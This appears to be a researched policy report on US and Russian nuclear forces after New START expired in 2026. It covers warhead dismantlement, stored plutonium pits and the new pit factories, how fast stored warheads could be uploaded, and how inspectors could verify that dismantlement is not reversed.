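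His account leaves out Russia's part. Moscow suspended the treaty in 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to *New START Expiry* from RUSI, a British defence institute. The nuclear policy expert Pavel Podvig, quoted in Meduza's *The last nuclear guardrail falls this week* (2026), thought the treaty's inspections, data exchanges and notifications were more valuable than its caps. By that measure, Russia's suspension had already removed much of the treaty's value. Meduza also describes Russian alarm at President Trump's plans for a large missile defence, a dispute that would have existed even if the United States had no warheads in storage.

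The complaint about return potential is old and has a sound technical basis, but Russia had tolerated the problem before. In 2020 it offered to extend New START without conditions, even though the Trident tubes and B-52s were still in dispute and the United States had well over a thousand warheads available to reload.

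## What happens to the plutonium when a warhead is dismantled?

Russia's complaint about return potential concerned warheads that a crew could reload. A crew can't reload a dismantled warhead, but its plutonium pit and second stage usually survive, and those are the hardest parts to make. The United States stores at least 15,000 pits from old warheads, but it hasn't yet shown that it can make 30 new ones in a year.

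### Taking a warhead apart

Kristensen and colleagues report that most retired American warheads are stored in an underground complex at Kirtland, near Albuquerque, before dismantlement. Federal agents drive them in armoured trucks to the Pantex Plant, near Amarillo, Texas. Technicians check each weapon's identity and X-ray it for loose or cracked parts before opening it.

Technicians remove the outer case, the electronics and the tritium reservoir, and separate the two nuclear stages. The most dangerous step is removing the high explosive from the plutonium pit. Many older warheads contain an explosive that a fire or a hard knock could set off, so technicians work on them in a round concrete room with several metres of gravel on its roof. If the explosive went off, the gravel would fall in and trap most of the plutonium. Some later designs use insensitive high explosive, which is much harder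 to set off by accident, so technicians can work on them in ordinary reinforced bays.

Pantex burns the explosive, and it crushes or shreds casings and many of the electronics, partly because their shapes are secret. The tritium reservoir goes to the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, where workers recover the gas for other warheads. The second stage goes to the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, still sealed in its metal can. The pit stays at Pantex, in a container inside a guarded bunker.

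Dismantlement therefore mostly destroys parts that a country can replace without a plutonium plant. Replacing them can still be difficult, as the trouble with the W68's explosive showed.

### Warheads taken apart and pits in storage

The Department of Energy (2024) reported that the United States dismantled 12,088 warheads from fiscal year 1994 through fiscal year 2023. Its figures, grouped into periods, show that the pace has fallen.

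| Fiscal years | Warheads dismantled | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–1996 | 3,826 | 1,275 |
| 1997–1999 | 1,766 | 589 |
| 2000–2006 | 1,607 | 230 |
| 2007–2009 | 1,549 | 516 |
| 2010–2013 | 1,204 | 301 |
| 2014–2017 | 1,020 | 255 |
| 2018–2020 | 711 | 237 |
| 2021–2022 | 336 | 168 |
| 2023 | 69 | 69 |

The pace of dismantlement is partly a choice. Pantex dismantled 253 warheads in 2006 and 545 in 2007, when the Bush administration wanted faster work. Since then it has needed much of its space and staff to upgrade warheads that remain in service. It dismantled 69 warheads in fiscal year 2023. Kristensen and colleagues note that Pantex beat its dismantlement goals that year, so the goals were presumably modest.

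The department reported about 2,000 retired warheads awaiting dismantlement in September 2023. Kristensen and colleagues' estimate of 1,342 for February 2026 implies that the queue shrank by roughly 270 a year, about four times the 2023 rate. Pantex did hire more staff, but the 1,342 estimate may well be too low.

Figures for pits are much rougher. The Department of Energy planned for up to 20,000 in an environmental study of Pantex, and Kristensen and Korda's estimate is close to that limit. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *U.S. Nuclear Agency Releases Environmental Impact Statement* (2026), puts the number at more than 15,000.

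The government holds some of these pits as a strategic reserve for possible use in weapons and has declared others surplus, but it doesn't publish how many are in each group. Independent analysts in the early 2000s thought the strategic reserve was about 5,000 pits. If that is still right and the total is 15,000, about 10,000 are surplus. That number is at least plausible, because in 2022 the government planned to dispose of 34 tonnes of surplus plutonium, enough for about 8,500 pits at roughly 4 kilograms each, although some of that plutonium was never in a stored pit.

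### Three ways back into a weapon

The easiest way to use a stored pit is to put it into a warhead of the type it came from, with fresh explosive and other new parts. Engineers already have test results for that combination. American upgrade programmes have mostly done this, including those for the B61-12 and B61-13 bombs and the W80-4, a warhead for a new cruise missile. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which builds American warheads for the Energy Department, announced in September that the Y-12 plant had finished the second stages for the B61-13 seven months early (NNSA, 2026).

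A pit can also be reused in a warhead of a different design. In the 1980s the Lawrence Livermore laboratory designed a missile warhead, the W89, which, according to published accounts, would have used pits from the retired W68. The government cancelled the missile before the warhead entered production. In its 2010 policy review, the Obama administration listed this kind of reuse among its preferred ways to extend the life of the arsenal, ahead of making new nuclear parts.

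A pit can be reused in another design, however, only if it fits the space inside the new warhead and the new explosive can compress it evenly and fast enough. Insensitive explosive holds less energy per unit of volume than the older kind, so a pit from a warhead with the older kind may not work with it. The first stage must also release enough energy to set off the second, with some margin for aging. Without nuclear tests, engineers have to assess all this with old test data, computer models and experiments that stop short of a chain reaction. NNSA's *Draft Pit Production PEIS* (2026), an environmental study of its plans for new pits, acknowledges that the agency must keep developing ways to certify "designs without extensive test histories".

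The third option is to melt the pit and cast a new one. The United States stopped producing plutonium for weapons in the late 1980s, so it makes new pits from old plutonium. Remanufacturing avoids most problems of fit and age, but it requires a pit factory. The stored pit saves the country only the work of producing plutonium.

The W87-1, which will replace the W78 on land-based missiles, is the main programme that needs newly made pits. Its pit resembles the one in the existing W87, and the United States built only a little over 500 W87s. It is less clear whether the Navy's planned W93 will need new pits. Officials have said its nuclear parts will follow designs the country has already deployed or tested, so it could use either old pits or new copies of them.

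Critics think NNSA has dismissed reuse too quickly. In *Formal Comments on the Pit Production Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement* (2026), Nuclear Watch New Mexico objected that the agency cites ageing to rule out reusing some 15,000 stored pits. *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026) argues that the United States can maintain its land-based force without building new warheads, unless it wants to put more warheads on each missile. The Air Force's plans support this argument, since it plans to deploy 400 of its new Sentinel missiles and already intends to arm the first ones with old W87s.

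The best reply is that a force armed only with W87s would depend on a single type, so one fault could disable every land-based missile. But the W87-1 would be an imperfect backup, because its pit is so similar. Newly made pits would help if pits fail with age, but JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, found no imminent danger of such failure in its latest study.

### The price of new pits

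Los Alamos, in New Mexico, is the only American site that can make pits. It made about 30 for the W88 submarine warhead from 2007 to 2011, then stopped. National policy is for Los Alamos to make 30 pits a year and a new plant at Savannah River to make 50. NNSA hopes to reach 30 a year at Los Alamos by December 2028, according to *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress.

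Nobody outside the government knows whether Los Alamos is making as many pits as the law requires, which was at least 10 in fiscal year 2024, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026. When The Washington Times (2025) asked whether it had met the requirement, an NNSA spokesman declined to answer because the figure is classified. The laboratory's director has said that it exceeded its production objectives. Yet in April 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a House panel that Los Alamos had "just begun" making pits, according to Salem (2026), in *EnergySec*. ExchangeMonitor's *Murray questions pit master schedule* (2026) reported that a month later David Beck, a senior NNSA official, predicted that the laboratory's pits would triple by the end of the year, but the starting number isn't public.

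The targets are rising anyway. Liang (2026) reports in *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* that, in a February memo, Beck wanted Los Alamos to make 60 pits a year by the end of 2028 and be able to make 100. In August the head of NNSA spoke of making 100 pits by December 2028, apparently as a total and not a yearly rate. NNSA is also studying production of up to 80 pits a year at Los Alamos and 125 at Savannah River, a total of 205. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*, the policy is still 30 and 50.

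Savannah River is further behind. GAO reported in February that the plant's main building might cost more than $22 billion, up from an early range of $6.9 billion to $11.1 billion. By October NNSA had set the baseline at $23.5 billion, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026). Arms Control Today's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* (2026) reports that NNSA expects to finish the plant between late 2031 and mid-2035, although officials told GAO that the September 2035 date might slip.

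The Los Alamos Study Group (2026), a local watchdog that opposes the programme, added up NNSA's budget requests for plutonium work at all sites and found about $20 billion through fiscal year 2026 and another $5 billion for 2027. NNSA's plans for 2029 include about $1.7 billion for the Los Alamos programme, apart from the main construction projects. That comes to roughly $58 million per pit at 30 pits a year, or $29 million at 60. Some of the money pays for training and equipment that will last, so these figures overstate the cost of one more pit. No better estimate is available because, as of April 2026, NNSA still had no full life-cycle cost estimate that met GAO's standards.

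There is no public price for reusing a pit either. Reuse must cost something, because technicians have to inspect the pit and engineers have to certify the warhead that uses it. But the pit already exists, and the country owns far more pits than it could make in a lifetime. At 80 a year, replacing 15,000 pits would take about 188 years.

### How long would it take to rebuild?

Suppose a country with plants like America's takes apart 1,000 warheads and keeps the pits and second stages. To rebuild the warheads, it would need the other parts and enough trained people to assemble them. Between 2008 and 2018, Pantex rebuilt roughly 1,600 W76 warheads around their original pits, or about 160 a year. At that rate, rebuilding 1,000 would take a little over six years.

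A government in a hurry could probably work faster. Pantex took apart nearly 1,300 warheads a year in the mid-1990s, so it once had the rooms and staff to handle many more than 160 a year. A reasonable guess is three to six years for all 1,000, with the first ones ready in about a year. The supply of high explosives might cause the delay, since GAO reports that a new plant for making them at Pantex may be finished about four years late.

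If the country had destroyed the pits but kept the plutonium, the time needed to replace the pits would depend on its factory's output. Making 1,000 pits would take 33 years at 30 a year, 12.5 years at 80, and about five at 205.

The simplest way for a state to destroy a pit is to crush it or cut it up. In the 1990s the American analyst Matthew Bunn suggested stuffing hollow pits with steel wire, fed in through the narrow tube that normally carries the tritium gas. The wire would tangle inside and stop the explosive from compressing the pit properly. The W47 warhead's safety device worked on a similar principle, but a state could undo Bunn's version only by cutting the pit open and remaking it.

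Converting the metal to oxide powder makes reuse harder still, because a state has to turn the powder back into metal before casting it. The conversion also erases the pit's secret shape, so a government can show the material to inspectors more easily. If the oxide is mixed with other substances, the state also has to separate the plutonium chemically. Burning the plutonium in a reactor leaves what remains in intensely radioactive spent fuel, which workers can process only by remote control behind thick shielding.

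The IAEA has planning estimates of how long a state would need to turn each form of plutonium into metal parts for one bomb. The estimates assume the state has working plants and all the other components ready.

| Starting material | Work needed | IAEA estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Metal, including crushed pits | Melt, cast and machine it | 7 to 10 days |
| Pure oxide | Convert it to metal first | 1 to 3 weeks |
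| Oxide mixed with other material | Separate the plutonium, then convert it | 1 to 3 weeks, probably near the upper end |
| Spent reactor fuel | Separate it by remote control, then convert it | 1 to 3 months |

All these times are short because the chemistry is well understood. For an arsenal of hundreds of warheads, the longer delay comes from how many pits a factory can make. The United States had no production line running in 2012, so crushing pits would have been a serious commitment then. It will be a weaker commitment if Los Alamos and Savannah River reach 205 pits a year. Crushing pits would probably delay Russia much less, because it has kept its warhead industry working.

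### Surplus plutonium for reactor companies

NNSA (2022) preferred to dilute all 34 tonnes of surplus American plutonium so that it would not be "readily usable in nuclear weapons". Workers would convert pits to oxide, blend the oxide with other material and bury the mixture in a salt formation in New Mexico. The United States had pledged to dispose of 34 tonnes under a 2000 agreement with Russia. Russia suspended the agreement in 2016 and formally left it in 2025.

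In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Department to halt this programme, except where it had legal obligations to South Carolina. The department now wants companies to use the plutonium as reactor fuel. According to the Department of Energy (2026), it began negotiating with five companies on 27 May 2026 over nearly 20 tonnes, enough for almost 5,000 pits at 4 kilograms each.

The Trump administration's plan to give start-ups plutonium from Cold War weapons covers only surplus material, so it takes nothing from the strategic reserve. If the start-ups succeed in using the plutonium as reactor fuel, what remains in the spent fuel will be harder to recover than plutonium in a diluted powder. But the United States has no reactors that run on mixed plutonium and uranium oxide fuel (Kovac, 2026, *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons*). Each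 company would also have to pay for its own processing plant.

Savannah River's pit factory will occupy an unfinished plant that the government began building to turn weapon plutonium into reactor fuel. Defense Daily's *NNSA Kicks Can on Facility Crucial to Disposing of Old Warhead Cores* reports that NNSA also said its drive to make new pits delayed the disposal of old ones. The delay leaves surplus pits intact, and an intact surplus pit is physically no different from a reserve pit.

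## How fast could stored warheads return to missiles after New START?

When New START expired on 5 February 2026, the United States had about 1,830 long-range warheads in storage and Russia had about 810. Each country could now load them without breaking a treaty. American crews could load bombers within weeks and submarine missiles within months, but loading more warheads onto land-based missiles would take years.

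### How the limits ended

The last New START inspection took place in March 2020, long before the treaty's limits ended. In early 2023, President Putin suspended Russia's participation. He said Russia would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine, and that future talks would have to involve France and Britain. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States did the same in response. Kristensen and colleagues report that the two countries had by then carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,017 notifications.

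Russia said it would still keep to the numerical limits, and it seems to have nearly done so. In reports quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, though its 2024 report said Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of that year.

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The offer didn't include verification. According to Knox, Russia's foreign minister said no negotiations were necessary and Washington only had to state that it wouldn't exceed the limits. President Trump told a reporter that the offer "sounds like a good idea to me", but he apparently didn't answer Russia before the deadline.

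On New START's final day, reports conflicted over whether its limits would continue. TWZ cited an Axios story that American and Russian negotiators, in Abu Dhabi for talks on Ukraine, were working on an informal promise to keep the limits for at least six months. Trump wrote the same day that experts should work on "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of extending the old one. When a journalist asked whether the two countries had a temporary agreement, the White House press secretary answered, "Not to my knowledge." Two days later, Lewis and Stein (2026) described a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months in the arms control podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*. If there was such a deal, it ran out in early August.

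### Land-based missiles

The United States has 400 Minuteman III missiles on alert. Each carries one warhead, though the Air Force originally fielded the missile with three. About half carry the W78 and the rest carry the newer W87. The Air Force also keeps 50 empty silos ready to receive stored missiles.

Estimates of this force's maximum load range from 800 to 1,000 warheads. Kristensen and colleagues think only the 200 missiles with W78s can take more warheads, up to three each. With one warhead on each of the other 200 missiles, the total would be 800, which is also the number of warheads they think the Air Force has for these missiles. *The Aftermath* reaches the same total but says the missiles with the Mk21A, a shell that protects a warhead as it re-enters the atmosphere, are the ones that can take more. This looks like a slip, since the Mk21A is still in development for the Sentinel,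 the Minuteman's replacement.

Payne and Schneider give the higher figure of 1,000. The extra 200 warheads would probably have to be stored W87s, but it's unclear how many W87s one Minuteman can carry. The Air Force also plans to use old W87s on its first Sentinels. The lower figure therefore has better support. Filling the 50 empty silos wouldn't raise it, because the Air Force would run out of warheads first.

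At least some of the missiles would also need a new payload bus, the platform that carries several warheads and releases them one at a time. Knox expects the whole job to take several years because of shortages of staff and infrastructure. Payne and Schneider estimate three to four years, which for 200 missiles is roughly one a week. Knox opposes uploading and Payne and Schneider support it, but both cite the same online seminar from May 2025, so this is closer to one estimate than two.

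The Air Force hasn't published its own schedule for returning stored warheads to missiles. After New START expired, its bomber and missile command told TWZ that it had the capability and training to put several warheads on its Minuteman missiles "if directed by the President". The statement, in TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*, didn't mention how long this would take or what it would cost.

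The same command has to keep the ageing Minuteman missile working while it prepares for its replacement, the Sentinel, which is years late. Testifying for the command in 2026, Davis told a Senate committee that there was "no remaining margin in our legacy forces". The Pentagon has already let the Air Force fly fewer Minuteman tests each year to save parts. In 2020 the Air Force estimated that a three-year delay to the Sentinel could leave about 85 fewer missiles on alert. Kristensen and colleagues suggest that the Pentagon might then put extra warheads on the remaining missiles. Such an upload could replace the lost warheads without enlarging the force.

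### Submarine missiles

Two of the Navy's 14 Trident submarines are usually in overhaul. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* calculates that the other 12, with 20 missile tubes each, could have 240 missiles ready. The last detailed American declaration, in 2022, listed 220.

Estimates of how many warheads a Trident can carry also differ. TWZ gives a maximum of 14, depending on the type, while Knox and *The Aftermath* use eight. Payne and Schneider doubt that 14 is practical, even though they want a larger force. A heavier load shortens the missile's range, so the submarine would have to patrol closer to its targets, in a smaller area of sea, where an enemy could find it more easily. For this reason, eight is the better figure for planning.

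The United States has about 1,920 warheads for these missiles and deploys about 970 of them, which leaves 950 spares. At eight warheads each, the 220 missiles the Navy had ready in 2022 could carry 1,760, or 790 more than are deployed. With 20 more missiles at sea, the Navy would have room for all 1,920. Even with 14 warheads on each missile, it couldn't add more than the 950 spares, because it has no others that fit.

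Reopening the 56 tubes that the Navy closed under New START wouldn't raise this maximum either, but it would let the Navy spread the warheads over more missiles. Twelve submarines with 24 tubes each could carry 288 missiles, so the same 1,920 warheads would average fewer than seven per missile instead of eight. The Navy would need 48 more missiles to fill the tubes.

Spreading the warheads across missiles is useful because launching a missile uses every warhead on it. If every Trident carried eight warheads, a president would have few ways to order a small strike from a submarine. For this reason, *The Aftermath* estimates that a realistic upload would add 400 to 500 warheads, rather than the theoretically possible 800 to 900.

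Each submarine would have to return to port to take on warheads. Knox estimates six months for the whole fleet, a figure from the same May 2025 seminar. Reopening the tubes would take several months or even years, according to *The Aftermath*, and would face strong opposition inside the government.

### Bombers

The United States has about 780 nuclear weapons for its bombers: 280 bombs for the B-2 and 500 cruise missiles for the B-52. About 300 are at bomber bases and the rest are in the depot at Kirtland, in New Mexico. Knox thinks the Air Force could move the other 480 to the bases within weeks. Crews could then load them onto aircraft in days or weeks, but they haven't kept bombers armed and on alert since the early 1990s. *The Aftermath* warns that returning to that practice would expose the weapons to accidents and terrorist attacks.

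The end of New START made hardly any difference to the bombers. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, so the Air Force could have moved all 480 weapons to the bases while the treaty was still in force.

The treaty limited the number of nuclear bombers, and the current fleet still includes 30 B-52s that can carry only conventional weapons. The Air Force converted 41, but some of these are presumably no longer in the active fleet. Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 pilot, thinks the wiring is probably still in place and that changing the bombers back would be fairly easy, but Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said it would cost "a great deal of money".

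Converting these aircraft would give the Air Force more nuclear-capable bombers but no more nuclear weapons. By Knox's figures, a B-52 can carry 20 cruise missiles, so the 42 aircraft that are already nuclear-capable have room for 840, but there are only 500. That missile is the only nuclear weapon approved for the B-52, and its replacement isn't due until about 2030. The extra aircraft would be useful mainly as substitutes if an enemy shot down some of the others.

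### How many warheads could each country add?

The table applies Semenov's method to early 2026 estimates of deployed warheads. The method takes the smaller of two numbers, the empty places and the spare warheads that fit them. The figures for the supply of submarine and bomber weapons come from Knox, who used 2025 estimates, but the estimated size of the American stockpile hasn't changed since then.

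| | Deployed now | Empty places | Spare warheads that fit | Could add | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | Three to four years |
| Trident (220 missiles) | 970 | 790 | 950 | 790 | About six months |
| Bombers | 300 | about 830 | 480 | 480 | Weeks |
| Total | 1,670 | | 1,830 | 1,670 | |

The United States could therefore double its deployed strategic force, from 1,670 warheads to 3,340. With 240 Tridents instead of 220, the total would be 3,500, which is also Knox's maximum.

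At 3,500, the United States would have deployed every strategic warhead in its reserve. If one type then developed a fault, there would be no spares, even though replacing faulty warheads is one of the two official reasons for keeping a reserve. A president who wanted to keep some protection against faults would have to stop well below 3,500.

The United States could probably add 900 to 1,000 warheads within about six months. These would be all 480 bomber weapons and the 400 to 500 warheads that *The Aftermath* considers realistic for submarines. Most of the rest would take years to add or would limit the choice of targets.

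Uploading is cheap because the missiles and warheads already exist. Payne and Schneider cite a 2020 Congressional Budget Office estimate that reaching 3,500 warheads would cost the Pentagon a one-time sum of about $100 million, not counting inflation since then. Knox, citing the same study, writes that a longer competition with Russia could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, because it would require new warheads and delivery vehicles once the reserve was empty.

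Russia's deployed force could grow by less than that of the United States. *The Aftermath* estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines, and Knox gives 386 for its bombers, for a total of about 1,000 or slightly more. But the latest estimate of Russia's strategic reserve is only about 810 warheads, so the reserve would run out before every available slot was filled. Loading the whole reserve would raise Russia's deployed force from about 1,800 warheads to 2,600. Knox expects the timing to be similar to that of the United States, with bombers first and land-based missiles last.

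The Russian figures are much less certain. Some analysts think Russia could add thousands of warheads, partly because its factories can make new ones. Payne and Schneider also point out that Russia has had time to load extra warheads in secret since the last inspection. Based on the State Department's reports, a large secret upload before 2025 is unlikely, but a small one is possible.

### What have the two governments done since February?

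As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor Russia has announced putting extra warheads on its missiles, and the US Navy hasn't announced reopening any submarine missile tubes. A small upload could escape public notice, because a satellite can't count the warheads under a missile's nose cone and the two countries no longer exchange data.

In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million for reopening the Trident tubes, to be spent after 1 March 2026. An earlier law lets the Air Force restore nuclear weapons to the converted B-52s. Neither law requires an upload. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight* reports that Congress has also required the Air Force to keep at least 400 land-based missiles available indefinitely, but this rule doesn't set the number of warheads they carry.

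Other American statements describe options. In June 2025 General Thomas Bussiere, then head of the Air Force's bomber and missile command, said that "there may be a direction to provide additional capacity" once the treaty ended. A spokesperson for the command added that being able to load more warheads didn't mean the Air Force would do it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Ready to Deploy More Nukes Once Arms Control Treaty Ends* (2025). The command's statement to TWZ after the treaty expired was equally conditional. The Russian ambassador Gennady Gatilov may have been referring to this statement when he told Sputnik that Washington had declared itself ready to use its stored capacity.

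In March 2026 the Air Force launched a Minuteman III with two unarmed re-entry vehicles, according to Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor's *Two re-entry vehicles featured in latest Minuteman III test, AFGSC says* (2026). The Air Force had carried out similar tests while New START was in force, so this one is weak evidence that the government has decided to return stored warheads to missiles, even though it came a month after the treaty ended.

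In August, after six months without the treaty, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported that Washington had declined a dialogue under current conditions and wanted a "better" agreement that included China. A source told the newspaper that the two countries were holding no talks on the subject and that Russia saw no point in making new proposals. Any informal six-month restraint would have ended that week, and neither side announced a replacement.

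Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen on 19 November for their countries' first three-way summit. They agreed to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and repeated that no one can win a nuclear war. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no date for the dialogue and announced no arms control talks. Putin acknowledged that their declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply.

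The summit did produce a hint of movement on China's position. China has long refused to negotiate limits until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's statement before the meeting left out this condition. That morning, however, Trump told Fox News that when he asked China to stop building weapons, it asked whether he would cut 2,000 American ones. That is slightly more than the entire American reserve. Trump called this "a hard thing", though he also said a country needs only about ten nuclear weapons. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) quotes Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, who thought the meeting could at best begin a process leading to sustained talks.

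### Should the United States upload?

Supporters of uploading argue that the United States now has to deter Russia and China at the same time. *Why US strategic nuclear forces must expand after New START* (Amato 2026), an Atlantic Council paper, proposes about 2,400 deployed warheads in the near term. Amato argues that if the United States fought one of the two countries, the other might take advantage, and the president would need enough weapons left to deter it. Amato doesn't think this requires matching Russia and China combined. Amato also expects the United States to lose some bombers in conventional fighting before any nuclear strike. The Atlantic Council discloses that Northrop Grumman, which makes the B-2 and B-21 bombers, sponsors its work on strategic forces.

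Amato's proposed 2,400 warheads consist of about 900 on land-based missiles, 1,440 on submarines and 60 bombers counted as one warhead each. By the same counting rule, the present force is about 1,430 warheads, so Amato wants roughly 970 more. The submarine part is feasible because it requires six warheads on each of 240 missiles. The land-based part is harder because it requires 100 more warheads than Kristensen and colleagues think the Air Force has for these missiles. The work would also probably last until about 2030, which is late for a near-term plan.

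Payne and Schneider's main argument is about time. China is building missile silos and underground bunkers faster than the United States is replacing its old weapons, and they doubt that a force within New START's limits could threaten all these targets. Writing in mid-2025, they estimated that the United States could load all its Tridents and almost half its Minutemen by mid-2027 if it started soon. They chose that date because Xi has reportedly told his forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by then. The replacement submarines and missiles will arrive too late to help.

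Opponents reply that Russia and China would respond to an upload, leaving the United States no safer. Knox expects Russia to match an American build-up despite the cost of its war in Ukraine, and doubts that American industry could keep up once the reserve was gone. China has about 600 warheads, far fewer than the United States or Russia, and a larger American force would give it another reason to refuse limits. *The Aftermath* adds that each country would end up with hundreds more warheads aimed at it.

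Critics have a stronger case against adding warheads to land-based missiles, because each silo would become a more tempting target. Knox warns that a president would then feel more pressure to launch the missiles on warning of an attack, before knowing whether the warning was real. Submarines at sea don't have this problem because an enemy can't easily find them.

According to Amato, some analysts who favor restraint also argue that the present force has enough margin to deal with China's growth, because the Obama administration found in 2013 that up to a third of deployed warheads were unnecessary. Amato disagrees because China had far fewer weapons at the time and relations with Russia were better. That criticism is fair, but the newer requirement is classified, so outsiders can't check whether it is higher.

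Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, made a more practical case for keeping the limits. About two days before the treaty expired, she told senators that another year under the limits wouldn't stop the United States from preparing for China's build-up and would avoid "a rapid upload campaign" by Russia in that time. The Arms Control Association still favours mutual restraint. In *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), a statement to a nuclear ban treaty conference that ended on 4 December, it asked governments to press the nuclear powers not to add warheads to their existing delivery vehicles.

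The time estimates support waiting, at least for bombers and submarines. If the United States can add 900 warheads within about six months, it loses little by keeping them in storage until Russia or China does something that requires a response. Payne and Schneider could object that a crisis over Taiwan might not last six months and that loading warheads during one could make it worse, but this supports a modest upload of submarines, which takes months, more than a full upload of every missile. Only uploading the land-based missiles requires a decision years in advance, and they are the most dangerous place to put the extra warheads.

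## Can anyone verify that disarmament will not be undone?

New START's inspectors could count the warheads on a missile but not those in a depot. Under a treaty that eliminated stored warheads, inspectors would have to confirm that a state had destroyed the warheads it declared, check that it hadn't hidden others, and watch for attempts to build new ones. Confirming destruction is the best understood of these tasks, because engineers have practised most of the steps. Finding hidden warheads is the hardest, since a warhead is small and inspectors wouldn't know where to look. Watching for rebuilding is easier if the state has closed its weapon plants, but it has to continue indefinitely.

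### Following a warhead to its destruction

Suppose a country agrees to dismantle 1,000 stored warheads. It starts by declaring the type, serial number and location of each one. *Everything Counts* (Pomper, Alberque and colleagues, 2022), a study of how to limit shorter-range warheads in Europe, found that even this list is hard to agree on. Technicians regularly replace a warhead's parts, and configurations vary, so governments may disagree about what counts as a warhead.

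Governments also keep warhead movements secret, so Pomper and colleagues propose exchanging historical stockpile records under cryptographic protection. In one such method, the country hands over an encrypted copy of every record at the start. Inspectors can't read the records yet, but they would notice any later change. They then choose a few entries, the country unlocks them, and the inspectors compare them with the warheads in the depot.

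**Tags and seals.** Inspectors attach a tag that is hard to copy to each warhead's container, and a seal that breaks if anyone opens it. When the container reaches the dismantlement plant months later, they can tell whether it is the same one and whether anyone has opened it. But a seal can't show whether the container held a real warhead to begin with.

Inspectors can check for plutonium by measuring the radiation it gives off. The energies of the gamma rays identify the type of plutonium, and the rate of neutrons helps show how much there is. But a detailed measurement would also reveal secrets about the warhead's design, which could help another country build one. An information barrier solves this by processing the measurement inside a closed device that displays only a red or green light.

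Either of two methods can determine which light the device shows. The attribute method checks for properties that any warhead of this kind should have, such as a minimum mass of weapon-grade plutonium. The template method compares the object with a recorded measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

An attribute check is simpler, but a plain lump of plutonium could pass it. A template check is much harder to cheat, but inspectors need a genuine warhead to make the template from. They could pick one at random from a missile on alert, since a country is unlikely to arm its own missiles with fakes. Both sides would have to guard the recorded template, because it contains the secrets that the barrier is meant to protect. Templates therefore make most sense for a large batch of one type, such as the American W76, and attributes for small batches or loose pits.

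Inspectors wouldn't have to measure all 1,000 warheads. If 50 of the containers held fakes that the device could recognise, checking 60 containers at random would find at least one fake about 95 percent of the time.

Inspectors can't watch technicians take a warhead apart, so they search the room beforehand, seal all but one exit and wait outside. When the parts come out, the inspectors check that only one container holds plutonium, then search the room again. They put a new seal on that container and track it until the country destroys the plutonium core, or pit, inside. If they stopped tracking it once it left the room, the country could put the pit into another warhead.

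The cost of such inspections is modest. A 1997 study by the US Department of Energy, cited by Mayhew and colleagues, estimated that a first inspection at Pantex would cost $2.5 million to $12 million, or about $5 million to $23 million in 2024 prices. The highest figure included keeping inspectors at the plant permanently. The new pit factory at Savannah River will cost about a thousand times as much.

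### What the trials found

The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked from 1996 to 2002 on the Trilateral Initiative, which was meant to let the agency confirm that plutonium from dismantled weapons stayed out of new ones, even while the plutonium was still in a secret shape. Their system used an information barrier and the attribute method to give yes-or-no results on whether an object contained plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapon-grade, and whether there was more than an agreed amount.

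According to Mayhew and colleagues, the American and Russian defence establishments both accepted this technical approach, but the three parties never put it fully into practice. One obstacle was trust in the device. The host country would want to take the agency's device apart, using undisclosed methods, to make sure it couldn't leak secrets, and the agency then couldn't be sure the host hadn't altered it. If the host rejected the device, it wouldn't explain why and might not return it. The usual remedy in later work is to build several identical devices and let inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take home to examine.

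Britain and Norway began a joint project in 2007 to find out whether a country without nuclear weapons could take part in such inspections. In a 2009 exercise, Norway played a nuclear-armed state and Britain sent the inspectors. They followed a mock bomb, which contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium, through dismantlement using tags, seals and an information barrier that the two countries had designed together. In 2010 the project tested how a host could admit inspectors to a sensitive site in Britain.

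The British and Norwegian teams showed that inspectors could track a mock weapon without seeing its secrets, and that designing the equipment jointly made it easier to trust. But the mock weapon contained cobalt, which is much easier to identify than plutonium, and everyone knew from the start what the object was. The exercise therefore tested the custody procedures better than it tested whether inspectors could recognise a fake.

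More than 25 countries have joined the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, founded in 2014. The partnership divides the life of a warhead under inspection into 14 steps. France and Germany tested the dismantlement step at a research centre in Jülich, Germany, in 2019 and 2022. A multinational team had to confirm that no one had secretly removed radioactive material from a room that the team couldn't enter during the work. The procedures worked, but the tests were small and used substitute material.

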